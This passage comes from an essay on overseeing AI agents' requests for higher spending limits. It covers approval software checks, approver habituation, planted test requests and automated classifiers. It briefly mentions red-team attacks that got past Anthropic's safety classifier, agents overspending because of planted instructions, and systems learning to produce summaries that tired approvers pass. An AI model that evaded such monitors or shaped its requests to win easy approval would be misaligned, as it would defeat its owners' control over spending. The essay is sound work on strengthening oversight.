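2. If the agent's last increase was less than 30 days ago, the software holds the request until the gap is over.
3. The software checks the request caps for the agent and the approver. If either has run out, the request waits.
4. The request joins the week's batch. The software adds up the increases in the batch and puts the largest cumulative multiples first.
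5. The approver sees the original baseline, the multiple, the past increases, the use of the current limit and the largest increase that the step limit allows.
6. The approver decides on each request separately. If an increase would take the limit past a doubling of the baseline, the approver also answers the three written questions.
7. The software checks the amount the approver entered against the step limit, and checks the ceiling again.
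8. The software raises the limit, logs the change and sets the increase to expire after 180 days.

Suppose three approvals have raised an agent's limit to $1,728, and the person running it asks for $2,500. The request is under the ceiling, the last increase was 31 days ago and neither cap has run out, so the request reaches the approver. The screen shows that the largest permitted limit is $2,074. That is more than twice the agent's baseline, so the approver has to give a reason for granting it. If the approver types $2,500 anyway, the software rejects the figure and prompts for another.

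The mechanical checks come first because they take none of the approver's attention and work just as well when the approver is tired. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar order for agents' actions in general, in which deny rules have absolute priority, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement.

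The step limit has to come after the decision because it applies to the amount the approver enters, which may differ from the amount requested. The second ceiling check matters most when agents share a ceiling. Fifty requests can each fit under a company's $80,000 total when the software checks them one at a time, but together exceed it if the approver grants them all.

### A year at 90 percent approval

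Suppose an agent requests 20 percent more at regular intervals, and the approver grants each request with probability 0.9, whatever happened before. Nine times in ten, a request multiplies the limit by 1.2, and otherwise the limit stays the same. The average factor is 1.18, so after n requests the expected cumulative multiple is

(1 + 0.9 × 0.2)^n

The table compares four designs after a year. The last column shows what happens if the approver refuses half of all requests instead of a tenth.

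| Design | Expected multiple, 90% granted | Expected multiple, 50% granted |
|---|---|---|
| 52 weekly requests | about 5,500 | about 140 |
| 12 monthly requests | 7.3 | 3.1 |
| 12 monthly requests, increases expire after 180 days without renewal | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 12 monthly requests, ceiling of 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

A strict approver who gets weekly requests still allows far more growth than a lenient one who gets monthly requests. With a ceiling of three, the limit can't exceed $3,000, however often the agent asks. At 90 percent approval and monthly requests, the limit has a better than 99.9 percent chance of reaching $3,000 within the year, so the ceiling effectively becomes the agent's limit.

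These figures aren't forecasts, because a support agent couldn't spend $5.5 million a month on tickets and would stop asking once it had enough. Real decisions also aren't independent. An approver who refuses a request because the agent wastes money will probably refuse the next one, which would stop the growth early. But an approver who gets 52 requests from each agent may tire and come to grant more than 90 percent of them. The formula also leaves out what the agent produces, so it can't show whether $3,000 a month is too much or too little.

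### How the devices interfere

The comparison assumes that people ask for a 20 percent increase however often they can ask. If they can ask only once a month, they may request 107 percent, the equivalent of four weekly increases. After twelve such requests, each granted with probability 0.9, the expected limit is about 3,300 times the original. Most of the benefit of asking less often disappears unless a step limit or ceiling prevents the larger requests.

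Batching and the history display both use up the approver's attention. Hossain and colleagues measured a median decision time of 16.3 seconds with a plain prompt and 33.2 seconds with a composed statement of the history. At those speeds, deciding fifty requests in one sitting would take about 28 minutes with the history instead of 14 without it, and the approver might be less alert by the end. A weekly batch of twelve or thirteen requests with the history would take about seven minutes.

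Written reasons become routine if the form appears too often, and a ceiling helps to prevent this. An agent with a ceiling of three passes only one doubling on the way up, so approvers for fifty such agents would write one reason for each agent's climb, apart from any for renewals.

Expiry can clash with the minimum gap. Suppose one increase expires on 1 June and the agent's most recent increase took effect on 20 May. If the software treats the renewal as a new increase, it will hold the request until 19 June, and the agent will work under a lower limit for 18 days. It would be better to exempt renewals from the gap if they don't raise the limit, but still count them towards the request cap.

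Expiry can also make the ceiling irrelevant. Without renewals, a 90-day expiry holds the limit to 1.73 times the baseline. A 180-day expiry allows six increases to overlap, which can raise the limit to 2.99 times the baseline, just under the ceiling.

Approvers may relax because they know the software has already checked a request. Something like this may have happened in Yan's experiment, in which people who had written standing rules saw fewer prompts. After adjustment for the action and its position, they were 26.4 percentage points more likely to approve overreach when prompted than people who reviewed every action (95 percent interval 14.7 to 38.1). The screen could counter this by listing what the software has not checked, such as whether the agent needs the money.

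### Why the approval rate is not enough

Suppose 1,000 limit requests include 30 that an approver ought to refuse. One approver finds and refuses those 30. Another refuses 30 requests at random, of which on average only about one is bad. Both approve 97 percent of requests.

A long run of approvals also doesn't show that the approver trusts the agent. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

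*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes sorting banks' AI agents into five tiers of autonomy, from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. An agent whose software requires approval every time belongs in T2 only if the approval log shows people taking time over decisions and sometimes editing or rejecting proposals. If the log shows them accepting proposals reflexively, the agent belongs in T3. By the same reasoning, a company whose approver grants every request within seconds should regard its agents as setting their own limits, up to the ceiling.

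Decision time can also mislead. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code submissions from AI agents. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, and the number of comments per review fell by 22 percent. Both changes suggest less scrutiny, yet the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of their reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half. The researchers think this is mostly because submissions waited longer in a queue. Software for limit requests should therefore measure how long the request is open and active on the approver's screen, not the time from request to answer.

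The reviewers may also have been right to approve more. The agents' code could have improved over the seven months, and the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. Approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

The wording of the comments showed little sign of the change. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) analysed 10,104 comments from the same group of reviewers in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*. Vocabulary, technical detail and the share of actionable comments did not steadily decline as reviewers gained experience. A model that compared the comments' meaning found that individual reviewers' comments had drifted, but in different directions, and it could only modestly distinguish early comments from late ones. An approver's written reasons may likewise look as good as before after the approver has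 stopped checking the figures behind them.

It helps to compare an approver's behaviour across requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time stays the same as decisions become more complex, and whether a reviewer stops asking for information when the stakes rise. An approver of limit requests should usually spend longer on an increase past $2,000 than on one from $1,000 to $1,200, and should sometimes open the list of past increases. Edits are worth recording too, because someone who changes the amount has probably thought about it.

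### Test requests that deserve refusal

A company can plant bad requests to see whether approvers refuse them, which none of these measures shows directly. The finance paper recommends planting proposals that are materially wrong but harmless, which the software intercepts before they take effect. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that human review is meaningful.

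A test limit request has to contain a fault that the approver could find. For example, it might come from an agent whose project has ended, repeat a request that the approver granted last week, or list 98 percent use when the log on the same screen shows 40 percent. If the approver grants it, the software doesn't change the limit and tells the approver that the request was a test.

Test requests may also make approvers more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls when only one screen in ten contained a T. People often miss targets this rare. When the researchers added 50 extra screens to 250 ordinary ones and revealed the answer after each extra screen, the students found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. False alarms remained rare, so the students hadn't just started saying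 yes more often.

Later experiments in the same series suggest that the extra screens helped by making targets seem more common. They helped mainly with targets that resembled those on the extra screens. Approvers tested only with inflated usage figures may therefore learn to check usage but still miss a duplicate request, so the tests should cover several faults. The effect might also be smaller for approvers, because the extra screens made up a sixth of the total, a far larger share than most companies would plant.

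Airports have long used a similar method. Software inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to attend extra training. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) points out that some of these images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Test requests for higher limits should use real agents' names and plausible histories, or approvers will learn to recognise the tests rather than look for faults.

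A few tests give only a rough estimate of how often an approver catches bad requests. If an approver gets 20 tests among 600 real requests and refuses 10 of them, the true catch rate could be from 27 to 73 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That is enough to show that the approver catches some bad requests, but not to rank colleagues or detect a small decline. Pooling results from several approvers gives a better estimate for the process as a whole. Someone should also re-examine a random sample of refused requests, because an approver who refuses everything would pass every test.

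People adapt to whatever their employer measures. An approver who has to make edits can change $1,200 to $1,199, and one who has to take longer can leave the approval window open. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes. The finance paper calls for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use, and acknowledges that nobody has validated thresholds for separating careful from reflexive approval.

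### Improve the approver or automate the approval?

Anthropic makes the strongest case for automation. Its automated reviewer is a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. It blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study, while the testers refused 13.6 percent, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. If the testers had checked everything the classifier allowed, the share of commands caught would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

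Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to get past the classifier, which missed 12 percent of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7 percent afterwards. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier blocks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

The testers also used an ordinary permission prompt, so their result doesn't show how well people would do with a better one. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers refused 45 percent of unsafe requests with a plain prompt and 76 percent with a composed history. These figures can't be compared directly with the classifier's 89 percent, because the requests and the people were different, but they suggest that a better screen can greatly improve people's approval decisions.

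Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers should design oversight around what people need to do it well. They want breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and approvers who don't benefit from saying yes. They worry most that people who supervise a capable system gradually lose the skill and knowledge they need to step in. Giving routine requests to a classifier could make this worse, because an approver who sees only two unusual requests a year may no longer know what a normal one looks like.

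They also describe a feedback loop in which, if developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train systems on them, tired approvers can teach those systems to produce summaries that are easy to approve. Similarly, a classifier for limit requests would probably learn to grant nearly everything if a company trained it on decisions by approvers who did.

Their paper is an argument based on research into automation and human attention, not a trial of these measures with people who approve agents' requests. Some kinds of friction may not help much. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work in which forcing people to wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi don't reject automation altogether, and neither side relies on people to check everything. The two sides disagree more about how much judgement to leave to people and how much effort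 to put into supporting it.

Sending only the doubtful cases to a person is a compromise that still depends on that person's judgment. In Yan's experiment, people approved 46 percent of the overreaching actions a model passed on to them. The prompts described each action but didn't say what was wrong with it. A classifier that holds back a limit request should show the approver the evidence, such as "these 400 tickets are duplicates".

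### What a classifier can judge in a limit request

A dangerous command is usually dangerous on anyone's computer, but whether an agent should have another $400 a month depends much more on what its owner wants.

| Question | What or who can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the request comply with the ceiling, gap and request cap? | Ordinary software |
| Do the figures in the justification match the log? | Ordinary software or a classifier |
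| Does the extra spending come from the assigned task, a faulty loop or planted instructions? | A classifier that can see the agent's history |
| Is the extra work worth the extra money? | The owner |
| Should the money go to this agent or another one? | The owner |

A classifier needs the history of past increases as much as a person does. It can also help the owner with the last two questions, for example by estimating the cost per ticket, but it can't decide how much a resolved ticket is worth to the company.

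Yan makes a related distinction between what a task authorizes and what a person prefers. Among people who reviewed every action, 88 percent allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent allowed it to post publicly that they were travelling. Neither action was part of the assigned task, so a classifier that checked only for that would have blocked both, including the call that most people allowed.

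Automation can also remove the owner's decision. Google Cloud's *quota adjuster* monitors a customer's usage and requests a higher quota when usage nears the current one. According to Google Cloud, automated systems evaluate most such requests, using criteria that help a seller decide whether to supply more, such as available resources and how long the customer has used the service. But once a customer turns the adjuster on, a quota can rise repeatedly without anyone on the customer's side deciding to raise it.

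A ceiling makes automatic approval less risky, much as a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs, makes it less risky to let an agent run commands without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic figures showing that letting Claude Code do this reduced approval prompts by 84 percent. If an owner has already allowed an agent to spend up to $2,000 a month, a classifier could grant 20 percent increases up to that level. In the running example, it would grant the first three increases, and a person would decide the remaining four on the way to the $3,000 ceiling. The history should mark the first three as automatic so that nobody mistakes them for human decisions.

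A company can try this without settling the wider dispute. It can give both the classifier and its approvers the same test requests and a sample of good ones, then compare how many bad requests each lets through and how many good ones each blocks.
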